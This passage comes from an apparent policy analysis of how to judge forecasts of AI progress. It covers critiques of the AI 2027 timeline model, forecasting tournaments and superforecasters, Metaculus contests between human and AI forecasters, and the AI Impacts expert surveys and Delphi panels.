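The superexponential curve greatly reduces the effect of what looked like the most important disagreement in the model, the choice of threshold. Lifland's threshold is 80 times higher than Jurkovic's. Reaching it takes an extra 28 months with ordinary doublings but only about eight on the superexponential curve, before counting any speed-up in research.

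In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, a computational physicist writing as titotal (2025) examined the code and found little justification for that curve. When a reader cut the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the most likely arrival date was still in 2026. When run backwards, the model implied that AI research had become 66 per cent faster since 2022, although Jurkovic's own estimate was 3 to 30 per cent.

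The AI 2027 forecasters preferred a more complicated version, which starts from the date when AI outperforms the best people on a set of research engineering tasks and then adds the estimated time needed to close the remaining gaps. They had fitted a curve to past scores on those tasks, but titotal found that the simulation didn't use it and relied instead on dates the forecasters had entered themselves. The graph they showed the public didn't come from the model either, and Lifland agreed that it wasn't representative.

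To show how little the data settled, titotal drew six curves that one could defend as fitting METR's results, without endorsing any of them.

| Curve | Superhuman coder at Jurkovic's threshold | At Lifland's threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling 20% shorter | Mid-2026 | Mid-2026 |
| AI 2027's superexponential, Jurkovic's settings | Mid-2026 | End of 2026 |
| Exponential at the 2024–2025 pace | Mid-2027 | Mid-2029 |
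| Gradual acceleration | Mid-2029 | Mid-2031 |
| METR's long-run exponential | 2031 | 2035 |
| Growth that levels off | Never | Never |

No superhuman coder had appeared by mid-2026, which counts against the first curve and against the second curve at the lower threshold. The other four are still possible.

Kokotajlo, Lifland and their colleagues replied in December 2025 with *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*. They fixed a bug that had caused much of the model's poor fit to past data. Correcting the mistakes titotal had identified delayed the median forecast for a superhuman coder by nine months. With further changes prompted by another critic and some small improvements of their own, the median moved from August 2027 to November 2029 on Lifland's settings, and the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55 to 30 per cent. They defended the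 superexponential curve, arguing that an AI better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon, which steady doubling can never reach.

That argument supports some acceleration eventually, but it doesn't show when the acceleration begins or that each doubling should take 10 per cent less time than the last. The authors also say that a flawed model plus intuition is better than intuition alone. This is reasonable for someone choosing a career, but a government should still notice that checking the model moved the date by more than two years, with hardly any new information about AI. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* contends that titotal sometimes demands too close a match with past data. That may be right, but the authors hadn't checked how well the model reproduced the past before publishing it, which is a much easier test than Farmer and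 Lafond's.

### How the authors grade themselves

The AI Futures Project has compared its scenario *AI 2027* with events since it came out. It expresses the result as a pace: if a change took nine months in the scenario and twelve in reality, reality moved at 75 per cent of the predicted speed. When it graded the predictions for 2025, it found a pace of about 65 per cent. In August 2026 it put the figure at 70 to 90 per cent, depending on the measures and how they are averaged, and Kokotajlo used 75 per cent.

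These gradings aren't directly comparable because, for the later one, the authors removed some old predictions about benchmarks and computing power and changed how they assessed the speed-up in AI research. They describe the changes as minor and published a spreadsheet so that outsiders can check their estimates. But they still chose the predictions, the measures and the method of averaging. Sarma and colleagues recommend that independent institutions test influential models and compare the models' predictions with outcomes. For *AI 2027*, an outside grader could set the list of predictions before seeing the results.

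The scenario's self-assessment also reports misses. China hasn't consolidated its AI projects as the scenario described, the leading American companies are less secure than assumed, and a survey measure of how much the public cares about AI hasn't risen. The scenario was more accurate on the gap between the leading American and Chinese models, which it put at about six months, compared with about seven in another analysis.

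A pace of 75 per cent is also weaker support for the scenario's later chapters than it sounds, because much of what has happened so far would also have happened if AI had continued on its earlier trends. The scenario differs most from slower forecasts once AI systems do most AI research, and that part hasn't been tested. Kokotajlo nevertheless uses the pace to estimate when AI will automate coding, which assumes that the remaining steps will be late by the same proportion.

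### Forecasts that keep moving

The group now forecasts an "automated coder", the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Much of the shift came from new METR data, which persuaded both that horizons were doubling faster. But Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the horizon an automated coder would need from three years to one, because a new model had impressed him. At a doubling time of four months, that judgement alone moves his forecast about six months earlier. In August the forecasts moved slightly earlier again.

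The August model relies most on "coding uplift", which is how many times faster AI makes a company's programmers. In Kokotajlo's simple version, the uplift minus one doubles every five months until programmers are 20 times as fast. He puts the current uplift at 2, but a METR study found 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thinks was too low, and a survey of Anthropic's staff found about 4. If the doubling starts in August 2026, the date when programmers become 20 times as fast depends heavily on which starting figure is used.

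| Uplift today | Months to 20 times | Automated coder |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | 44 | Spring 2030 |
| 1.2 | 33 | Spring 2029 |
| 2 | 21 | Spring 2028 |
| 4 | 13 | Autumn 2027 |

A better measurement of present-day uplift would therefore narrow this forecast considerably, and a government could pay for one.

The group also made forecasts from time horizons and from AI companies' revenue. All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. However, agreement between related methods is weak evidence that any of them is right. The same people chose the settings for all three, and the three forecasts share the same model except for the estimate of how capable an automated coder has to be. Related methods can also be wrong together when forecasting costs. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared forecasts based on time with forecasts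 based on how much of a product companies had made, and found that the two usually missed in the same direction and by similar amounts.

The forecasts are also conditional on AI advancing as fast as is technically feasible. If governments or companies slow it down, slower progress than predicted won't show that the forecasts were wrong.

### Which outputs have passed a test

Cost trends have held up against later data for up to twenty years, at least for technologies whose costs were falling. The growth trend in AI time horizons has held up against a few months of later data. This is enough evidence for a testing agency to expect next year's models to handle considerably longer software tasks and to start writing harder tests now, but not enough to choose between forecasts of 70 and 1,600 hours for late 2027.

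No model's date for transformative AI has passed a test, and predicted dates for automated coding have moved by a year or more when modellers corrected errors or changed their minds about a threshold. In the one case where forecasters checked both, their forecasts of how governments and the public would react did worse than their forecasts of the technology. A minister can use these models to see which measurements would change the predicted date, but she shouldn't schedule a licensing law or a retraining programme around it.

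## Forecasting tournaments

Tournaments test people instead of models and have produced the best evidence that some people forecast better than others. Most of their questions resolved within about a year, but a cabinet planning AI policy also has to think about the next ten or twenty years.

### Skill at short range

Tetlock ran the first large study of this kind. Starting in the 1980s, he asked just under 300 professional advisers and writers on politics and economics to estimate the probability of events one to five years ahead, such as changes of leader or policy and movements in economic indicators. Participants answered questions both inside and outside their own fields, so he could compare specialists with well-informed outsiders. He published the results in 2005 as *Expert Political Judgment*.

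The specialists struggled to beat both the outsiders and a formula that assumed each kind of event would be as common as it had been before. Long Now, a foundation that promotes long-term thinking, describes the pundits in the book as no better than a "dart-throwing chimp", and many people remember the book that way. *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) rejects that reading. It says that the earlier study didn't show experts were no better than chance, and that it had no data on whether anyone can forecast more than five years ahead.

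Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers then entered a tournament run by IARPA, a research agency for the American intelligence services. Their team, the Good Judgment Project, recruited thousands of volunteers to answer questions about world politics, most of which resolved within a year. The project also experimented on the volunteers by giving some, chosen at random, a short course in reasoning about probability, and by having some work in teams and others alone.

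Training and teamwork both made forecasts more accurate. Tetlock and colleagues put the gain from training at 8 to 12 per cent and the gain from picking out the best forecasters, whom the project called superforecasters, at 25 to 40 per cent. If an ordinary volunteer had a Brier score of 0.20, training would lower it to about 0.18, while a superforecaster would score between 0.12 and 0.15. Superforecasters kept their lead in later years, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), so it wasn't just luck. A 2015 paper by Mellers, as reported in Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, found that superforecasters could tell what would happen from what wouldn't as reliably 300 days ahead as regular forecasters could 60 days ahead.

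Combining forecasts improves them further, and the best method depends on whether the forecasters share the same evidence. Suppose an event starts out at even odds and three analysts each put it at 70 per cent. If all three read the same report, the combined forecast should be 70 per cent. If each has an independent piece of evidence, their odds of 7 to 3 multiply to about 13 to 1, and the combined forecast should be about 93 per cent. A simple average would still give 70 per cent in the second case, which is far too low.

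### Forecasts made 25 years ahead

Tetlock also asked 13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997 about events up to 25 years away. Both groups estimated the chance that each of about twenty countries or groups would become a declared nuclear power. The 1997 group also considered 40 possible secessions and border changes. The last of these forecasts came due in 2022.

The table gives Brier scores, where lower is better. The "base rate" column shows the score of a formula that assigns every case a probability equal to the true frequency of change over the period, which nobody could have known in advance.

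| Subject | Years ahead | Base rate | Generalists | Specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New nuclear powers | 5 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| | 10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| | 25 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Border changes | 5 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| | 10 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| | 25 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The nuclear specialists did better than the generalists. For countries that acquired nuclear weapons within 25 years, the specialists had given an average probability of 72 per cent, against 9 per cent for those that didn't. The generalists' averages were 52 and 13 per cent. A follow-up paper, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, reports that the specialists' lead was larger for longer-range forecasts. But specialists in secession and border disputes did no better than anyone else over any time range.

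Tetlock and colleagues suggest that the underlying science explains the difference. The engineering needed to build a nuclear bomb is well understood and changes little. One of the 1997 forecasters could reason that many states were able to build one, but that only a few, in South Asia and North Korea, wanted it badly enough to defy sanctions. Nobody has an equally good theory of when a province will break away.

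This is the best evidence that anyone can forecast world politics decades ahead, but it is limited. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea became declared nuclear powers, so the specialists' success rests on three countries, even though the statistical tests count each country several times. The researchers deliberately chose subjects that change slowly, and they acknowledge that this made success more likely. But they also gave participants only about a minute per country and a scale with no options between 0 and 10 per cent, which if anything makes the results more impressive.

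The 1997 group also estimated the chance of nuclear war. The nuclear specialists put it at 5 per cent over ten years and the generalists at 13 per cent. No war happened, so the specialists scored better. They would have scored worse if one had, regardless of their record on nuclear proliferation. The two groups gave almost the same forecasts for the next 50 and 100 years, so knowing which group had the better record doesn't help anyone choose between those forecasts.

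The best method of combining forecasts at five and ten years was one that allowed for people having separate information. At 25 years, a simple average did slightly better, perhaps because special knowledge no longer helped much and most of the remaining disagreement was noise.

### The 2022 tournament on existential risk

The Forecasting Research Institute, where Tetlock is chief scientist, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The participants were 80 experts and 89 superforecasters (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025). *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a four-stage process that rewarded accurate forecasts and explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Participants answered 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, some resolving in 2024 and others in 2100.

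The median expert estimated a 3 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, about eight times the median superforecaster's estimate of 0.38 per cent, according to Longterm Wiki, an online reference site. The hundredfold gap that Narayanan and Kapoor cite is between the high estimates in one group and the low estimates in the other. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that after four months of discussion, with financial incentives for good arguments, neither group had materially changed the other's mind.

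By 2025, 38 of the questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the forecasts with the outcomes. Both groups had underestimated AI progress. The table shows the probabilities they had assigned to the actual results on three standard tests of language models and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025.

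| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (knowledge of many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

These four events weren't independent, because they all depended on language models improving faster than people expected. If they had been independent, they would favour the experts over the superforecasters by about 65 to 1. A cautious reader might treat them as one event, which would favour the experts by about 4 to 1 at most.

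Yet across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. This may be partly because the experts expected more change in general. They predicted that a kilogram of hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 in 2024, and the superforecasters predicted $4.50, but it cost $7.50. The experts also expected machines to capture 60 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually did. Expecting rapid progress made forecasts more accurate for AI but less accurate for green technology, which is a reason not to conclude that experts are better at forecasting technology in general.

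Both groups did much better than members of the public, but individual forecasters couldn't beat two simple formulas, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the group's median made the forecasts much more accurate, though even the median didn't clearly beat the trend formula. A government that wants next year's value for something it already measures could start by extending the current trend and save the cost of a tournament.

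### The continuing expert panel

In June 2025 the institute began surveying 339 experts from AI companies, universities and policy organisations, along with about 60 superforecasters and a large sample of the public. It sends them new questions roughly every month for three years. Unlike a one-off survey, this gives the organisers a record of each person's forecasts, which they can compare with that person's views on more distant questions.

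The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts from April and May 2026 on whether most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. It defines AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave this an 80 per cent chance and, assuming it happens, a median date of 2050 and a one-in-four chance that it happens by 2039. Superforecasters also gave an 80 per cent chance, with a median date of 2047.

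If the experts' median probability of AGI is 80 per cent, and their median date if it arrives is 2050, the chance of AGI by 2050 is about 40 per cent. A minister who hears "AGI by 2050" might think the experts consider it as likely as not, but the implied date for even odds is in the late 2050s. The same arithmetic gives about a 20 per cent chance by 2039, which probably matters more to someone planning a testing institute. These figures are approximate because the person with the median probability isn't necessarily the person with the median date.

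The panel's shorter-term forecasts have underestimated progress in at least two cases. In late 2025 the median expert expected the best score on a set of hard programming problems to be 14 per cent in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 per cent soon after the survey closed. But the set had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. A reader pointed out that the four best earlier models had each solved one problem, and three different problems in total, so GPT-5.2 solved only two more than their combined total.

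The other case is stronger. In April 2026 the panel forecast the longest time horizon that any AI would reach by the end of the year at an 80 per cent success rate. The longest was then 1.5 hours, and the median expert forecast 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. The median expert expected 8 hours by 2030, and the median superforecaster expected it by 2028. If the horizon doubles every 196.5 days, the slowest of METR's rates, it will reach 8 hours in early 2027.

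Over nine months, superforecasters raised their average rating of AI's likely importance by 2040 from 7.50 to 7.89 on a ten-point scale, and experts raised theirs from 7.86 to 8.06. Superforecasters were more sceptical than experts in 2022, but their median forecast dates for AGI and METR's tasks are now earlier than the experts'.

The wording of the panel's questions has also caused problems. In one question, panellists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid progress and estimated what share of the panel would choose each one in 2030 as the best match to events. An answer of 20 per cent for rapid progress doesn't mean a 20 per cent chance of rapid progress, because someone certain that progress will be moderate might still expect a fifth of the panel to choose "rapid" by mistake. The Forecasting Research Institute had reported the answers as if they were ordinary probabilities and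 corrected its report after critics objected, according to the comments on its *Introducing LEAP*. Another critic complained in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's…* (2025) that even the "slow" description was close to AGI, which left people who expect much less with no good option.

### Metaculus and the AI forecasters

Anyone can forecast on the website Metaculus, which combines the answers. Sarma and colleagues report that estimates based on its definitions of general AI fell from about fifty years away to about five by 2025. The estimates have not come closer since. In July 2026, the combined forecast was August 2028 for a "weakly general" AI and October 2032 for a fuller version that includes a test of robotics. The second date is 18 years before the expert panel's. Much of that gap may come from the definitions, because passing a fixed set of tests is easier than outperforming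 top professionals in every office job at a competitive cost.

Metaculus also runs contests between its best human forecasters and AI systems, and the AI systems have nearly caught up. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points a question, a difference easily explained by chance. In the second quarter of 2025, the gap had been 20 points. Four of the professionals still beat every individual bot. In September 2026, an AI won the site's seasonal cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth.

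The columnist Tim Harford reports that superforecasters score 68.9 on the Forecasting Research Institute's benchmark, the best specialised AI 68.8 and the public 62.8. De Neufville (2026) explains in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that "parity" here means the institute can't statistically distinguish superforecasters from the best AI. He works with a company that makes AI forecasters, though a year earlier he had argued that they weren't close to parity.

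A government could therefore soon get good short-range forecasts on hundreds of questions at little expense. Nobody has shown that the AI systems are better than people at long-range forecasting. Developers can test the systems' long-range accuracy in a new way, by running hindcasts, which are impossible with people who remember what happened. A twenty-year test would require a capable model trained only on text written before about 2006, and any later text in the training data would spoil the result.

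### From one year to twenty

One argument for trusting a forecaster with an excellent record on one-year questions to forecast 2046 is that careful reasoning about evidence should help over any time span. Also, the nuclear specialists who forecast most accurately at five years did so at 25 years too. Tetlock and colleagues add that giving a good record no weight would mean being certain that nothing can be learned from the past.

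As a rough check, the institute compared each participant's accuracy on the 2022 tournament's resolved questions with their estimates of long-run risk, and found correlations close to zero. The test is weak because it had 38 questions and participants of similar ability, and it can't show that short-run skill is useless at long range. But it does mean that nobody can currently settle the dispute about extinction by asking who has forecast better. *The promises and pitfalls of long term forecasting* suggests that the tournament's long-range answers are more like an opinion poll than a set of forecasts.

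One-year questions provide little help in judging forecasts of long-term risk. If an event has a chance f of happening each year, its chance of happening within T years is 1 − (1 − f)ᵀ. Suppose one forecaster puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 1 per cent a year and another puts it at 4 per cent. Over twenty years, the risks are 18 and 56 per cent, a difference that could decide whether a country passes a licensing law. But a year without a catastrophe is only about 1.03 times as likely under the first forecast as under the second, and ten such years in a row are less than 1.4 times as likely.

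The questions due in 2030 have the same drawback. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1 per cent chance and experts 9 per cent. If he does, the result favours the experts by 9 to 1, but if he doesn't, it favours the superforecasters by only about 1.1 to 1. Even if the sceptics are right, years without such events provide little evidence for their view.

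A short-run record can also favor forecasters who expect things to stay much as they are, because most of the dramatic events people worry about in world politics don't happen in a given year. This habit may be why superforecasters gave such low probabilities to the progress AI made. The nuclear specialists' knowledge stayed useful for 25 years because the causes stayed the same. If AI systems take over much of AI research, the causes of progress will change, and a forecaster's earlier record will be weak evidence of their accuracy after that point.

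Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2025), in *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, brought together 22 people, some worried about AI and others sceptical, to look for short-run evidence that would settle their disagreement. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 per cent, and the sceptics at 0.12 per cent. The participants had to find questions resolving by 2030 whose answers would change their minds the most. Tetlock calls this kind of exercise an adversarial collaboration, because opponents jointly design a test of their disagreement.

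Neither group moved far towards the other during the study. Both sides expect that learning the answer to one of the best questions they found, in 2030, would close the gap between them by only about one percentage point out of twenty, averaged over the possible answers. They were much closer on the broader question of whether AI will severely harm humanity within the next thousand years, which the sceptics put at 30 per cent and the worried group at 40. A good part of the dispute is therefore about how soon things could go badly wrong, and a government can't rely on evidence from the 2020s to resolve it.

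### Tying forecasts to the decision

Conditional forecasts can make a tournament useful to a cabinet. For example, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) asked what would happen to the economy if AI advanced rapidly. Conditional forecasts about policy are harder to interpret. Suppose forecasters put the chance of a serious AI accident at 12 per cent if parliament passes a licensing law and 6 per cent if it doesn't. They may think the law works well but expect parliament to pass it only after a frightening near miss. One remedy is to ask them to imagine that a coin toss decides whether the law passes, so that they don't treat its passage as evidence about the danger.

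AI forecasters may not be much help with conditional questions yet. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that they did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. People at the institute thought in 2026 that AI forecasters were still behind top superforecasters.

*A Better Crystal Ball* (2020), by J. Peter Scoblic and Tetlock, suggests that analysts start from a few scenarios, work out what each one implies for the next year or two, and turn those implications into a cluster of questions that forecasters can answer and organisers can score. No single answer is enough to choose between the scenarios, but together the answers show which one the world is moving towards. The Forecasting Research Institute's conditional trees put such questions in order, so that each one assumes a particular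 answer to the one before.

For example, suppose the cabinet must choose between building testing capacity and requiring licences. With the invented losses used earlier, it should build capacity if the chance of rapid progress is below 42 per cent and require licences if it is higher. The cabinet initially puts that chance at 30 per cent and asks three questions that resolve by the end of 2027. The probabilities in the second and third columns are also invented.

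| Question | Chance of "yes" if progress is rapid | Chance of "yes" if it isn't | Estimate after "yes" | Estimate after "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can an AI complete software projects that take a person several weeks? | 80% | 40% | 46% | 12.5% |
| Do AI systems do more than half the research at a leading AI company? | 50% | 10% | 68% | 19% |
| Does total investment in AI fall? | 10% | 30% | 12.5% | 36% |

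Neither answer to the investment question would move the estimate across the 42 per cent threshold, so on its own the question has no value to this cabinet. Answering the research question would reduce expected loss by about 3 units and answering the software question by about 1.2, compared with 9 for certainty about rapid progress.

The first two answers are linked, because an AI that does half of a company's research can almost certainly handle a software project of several weeks. A tree avoids counting the same evidence twice by asking about software projects first. If the answer is "no", the estimate falls to 12.5 per cent and the cabinet can stop there. If it is "yes", the estimate rises to 46 per cent and the cabinet asks about research. A second "yes" raises the estimate to 68 per cent, while a "no" returns it to the initial 30 per cent. A cabinet that acted on the first "yes" alone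 would switch to licensing by a narrow margin, and would regret the switch if the answer on research was "no".

The probabilities in the tree are forecasts too, and the result can depend on them. If forecasters put the chance of AI handling such projects even without rapid progress at 50 per cent instead of 40, a "yes" would raise the estimate only to 41 per cent, and the cabinet would keep building capacity. Before anyone knows the answers, the organisers should therefore collect these figures from several forecasters who disagree about AI and check whether each forecaster's figures lead to the same recommended policy.

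## Expert surveys and Delphi panels

A government can find out what AI researchers think by surveying a large number of them. The best-known such survey is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which the research project AI Impacts has run four times since 2016. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), nearly all the questions have stayed the same, so readers can compare results across rounds.

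### Who answers

AI Impacts surveys researchers who have recently published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. In 2023 it expanded from two venues to six, which roughly quadrupled the number of respondents. For the latest round, in December 2024, it sent 19,874 invitations and received 2,052 replies (10 per cent). It analysed 1,580 of these replies after removing people it had invited by mistake. These figures are from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, which came out in September 2026.

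Nine in ten invited researchers didn't reply, and those who did could differ a great deal from the rest. If half the respondents hold some view, anywhere from 5 to 95 per cent of the invited researchers might hold it. In 2023 AI Impacts compared response rates across groups and found that most groups had responded at similar rates. That makes a serious bias less likely, but the opinions of people who didn't reply are still unknown.

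Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the venues AI Impacts uses. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* and found academics more sceptical about explosive growth than people at the companies. A survey of published authors may therefore give later dates than one that reached more company staff. Company researchers see unreleased systems but have a financial interest in the technology, so it isn't obvious which group a minister should trust more.

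### One question in two wordings

AI Impacts asks some participants when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and asks others when all occupations will be fully automatable. TheZvi points out in *AI Impacts Survey* that the first question sets a very high bar because it includes physical work.

An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people can also do every occupation. The forecast date for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks, but in every survey round the researchers' answers have put it decades later. The table shows the year when the combined forecasts reach a 50 per cent chance, with the number of years after the survey in brackets.

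| Survey | Respondents | Every task | All occupations | Wait for occupations as a multiple of wait for tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 (45 years) | About 2136 (120 years) | 2.7 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 (38 years) | 2164 (142 years) | 3.7 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 (24 years) | 2116 (93 years) | 3.9 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 (18 years) | 2098 (74 years) | 4.1 |

The gap between researchers' forecast dates for tasks and for occupations narrowed from 104 years in 2022 to 69 in 2023 and 56 in 2024. This does not necessarily mean that their answers are becoming more consistent, because both dates have moved closer to the present, and the wait for occupations is now a slightly larger multiple of the wait for tasks than before.

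No individual contradicted themselves, because each participant answered only one version. But the two groups were large and came from the same pool of researchers, so chance is unlikely to explain a difference of this size. Sarma and colleagues say that the occupation question requires economic deployment as well as capability, but "automatable" means only that machines could do the work.

Participants may have thought about deployment anyway, and the two wordings may also have brought different work to mind. "Every task" might suggest the exercises in AI tests, while "all occupations" might suggest surgeons and plumbers, and whichever job will be automated last. According to Portfolio, AI Impacts considers the reason for such a large gap unclear, though the definitions and the way it asked the questions may both contribute.

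This is a severe test of validity, and its result is available without waiting until 2047. When two estimates of the same thing differ this much, neither is a sound basis for policy, and nor is their average. A minister who quotes 2042 without mentioning 2098 is relying on one of two conflicting estimates.

### Fixed years and fixed probabilities

AI Impacts also tested whether the form of the question affects the answers. It asked half the participants when the chance of an event would reach 10, 50 and 90 per cent, and the other half how likely the event was by each of three fixed years. Either way, each participant supplies three points on a curve of probability over time, which rises from 0 towards 100 per cent. AI Impacts fits a smooth curve to each person's points and combines the curves into a group forecast.

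Participants who gave probabilities for fixed years implied later dates than those who gave years for fixed probabilities. If people had settled beliefs, both forms of the question would produce the same curve. Sarma and colleagues estimate such framing effects at 10 to 15 years.

A careful researcher could give inconsistent forecasts depending on how a survey words its question. She might say there is a 50 per cent chance of human-level AI within 24 years. If AI Impacts had asked her about fixed years instead, she might have said 30 per cent within 20 years and 65 per cent within 50, and both figures would have seemed reasonable to her. A straight line between those two points reaches 50 per cent after about 37 years, 13 years later than her other answer.

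*Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) notes that the 2016 results left it unclear which form was more accurate, and that no statistical analysis supported the apparent difference. A government can't correct for the effect without knowing which form is more accurate.

Survey results also depend on how the answers are combined. Gruetzemacher's team surveyed people at three AI conferences in 2018 and asked when a single, broadly capable system could do 99 per cent of the tasks people are paid to do. The median answer for a 50 per cent chance was 50 years, but the mean was 106 because a few respondents gave very distant dates. For the occupation question in the 2016 survey, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) gives a median answer of 100 years, although the usual figure is about 120. Different ways of combining the answers probably explain the discrepancy.

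The choice of respondents also affects the forecasts. In the 2018 survey, attendees of a conference on human-level AI gave earlier dates, and were more confident in them, than attendees of the two mainstream conferences. An earlier survey by the computer scientist Toby Walsh found a similar spread. Two groups of experts gave median dates of 2065 and 2061, while people who had read an online article about a poker-playing AI gave a median of 2039.

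### Using the median in policy

Officials can still use the surveys if they check whether their decision depends on how the questions were worded. Testing capacity is worth building whichever date is right, but a retraining programme due to reach full size in 2042 could be half a century early if the answers about occupations are more accurate.

For decisions about the next few years, the early part of the forecast is more relevant than the median. In the 2023 survey, the estimated chance that machines could do every task reached 10 per cent in 2027, and the chance that they could do every occupation reached 10 per cent in 2037. That gap is ten years, compared with 69 between the medians. But ten years still matters a great deal to a government deciding whether it has time to pass a law, so using the early part of the forecast doesn't make the surveys adequate for that purpose.

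Answers about the danger of AI are much more consistent than answers about dates. In the 2024 round, researchers gave an average chance of 18.3 per cent that future AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. When AI Impacts pooled three versions of the question, the average was 18.2 per cent. Katja Grace, who has led all four surveys, writes in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that misunderstandings have led people to underestimate how robust the survey is. She has a point on this question, though consistent answers can still be wrong.

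The median on this question rose from 5 per cent in 2023 to 10 per cent in 2024, but this may reflect only a small change in opinion. People tend to give round numbers, so a median can jump from one to the next when only a few change their minds. Across the three versions, 51 per cent of researchers gave at least 10 per cent. If one in fifty respondents had answered 5 instead of 10, the median would have fallen below 10.

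The way a question is asked also affects the result. In another survey, of more than 4,000 AI researchers, only 3 per cent named existential risk as their main concern in answer to an open-ended question. Portfolio rightly says that the two results don't conflict, because a person can take an extreme risk seriously and worry more about something else. But a politician could quote one survey to make the profession look alarmed, or the other to make it look relaxed.

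### How a Delphi panel works

Participants in a survey never learn what the others said. A Delphi panel adds this step:

1. A facilitator chooses the experts and sends them all the same questionnaire.
2. The experts answer separately, and their names stay hidden from one another.
3. The facilitator sends everyone a summary, which usually gives the median, the spread of answers and some of the reasons.
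4. The experts reconsider, and those who remain far from the median explain why.
5. The facilitator repeats the process until the answers stop changing much, then reports the final median and whatever disagreement is left.

Delphi panels keep answers anonymous to stop senior or talkative people from dominating, and to let experts change their minds without embarrassment. Repeated rounds nearly always bring the answers closer together, but whether the answers become more accurate depends on why experts change them.

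Take five experts who estimate how many years an AI milestone will take, when the true answer is 10.

| | Answers | Median | Highest minus lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| First round | 10, 12, 20, 25, 40 | 20 | 30 |
| Everyone moves halfway to the median | 15, 16, 20, 22.5, 30 | 20 | 15 |
| Two experts accept the reasons for the low answers, and a third partly does | 10, 12, 14, 15, 30 | 14 | 20 |

When everyone moves halfway to the median, the disagreement halves, but the median is still wrong by ten years. However far people move towards the median, it doesn't change unless somebody crosses it. In the last row, the experts agree less closely than in the row above, but their median is much more accurate because the best-informed people kept their estimates and others found their reasons convincing. If the most persuasive expert had been the one who said 40, the same process would have made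 the median less accurate.

### The experiments and the critics

*The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (Rowe and Wright, 1999) reviewed experiments comparing Delphi with other ways of combining judgements. In most of them, Delphi groups were more accurate than an average of people's independent answers, and they usually did better than groups that held an ordinary discussion. But Delphi had no consistent advantage over other structured procedures, such as having people write down their answers before they meet. Some of the benefit may therefore come from using any structured procedure.

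These results apply to questions with known answers. Many of the experiments used students and general-knowledge questions, and gave participants figures without reasons. Rowe and Wright thought these laboratory versions differed from real Delphi panels in important ways, and that experts who exchanged reasons might do better. That is plausible for a question such as next year's spending on computer chips, where some people know more than others and can explain their reasoning. It is less plausible for the arrival of human-level AI, because experts who stick to their estimates may do so out of stubbornness rather than knowledge.

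Harold Sackman, a psychologist at RAND, had been much harsher in *Delphi Critique* (1975). He compared Delphi studies with the standards that psychologists apply to tests and questionnaires, and found that many fell short. Organisers wrote vague questions, chose their experts carelessly and rarely checked whether the results were reliable. He also thought that feedback pressured dissenters to conform, making the consensus partly artificial, and that anonymity freed experts from having to answer for their opinions. He recommended that governments and companies stop using conventional Delphi until somebody had established its scientific basis.

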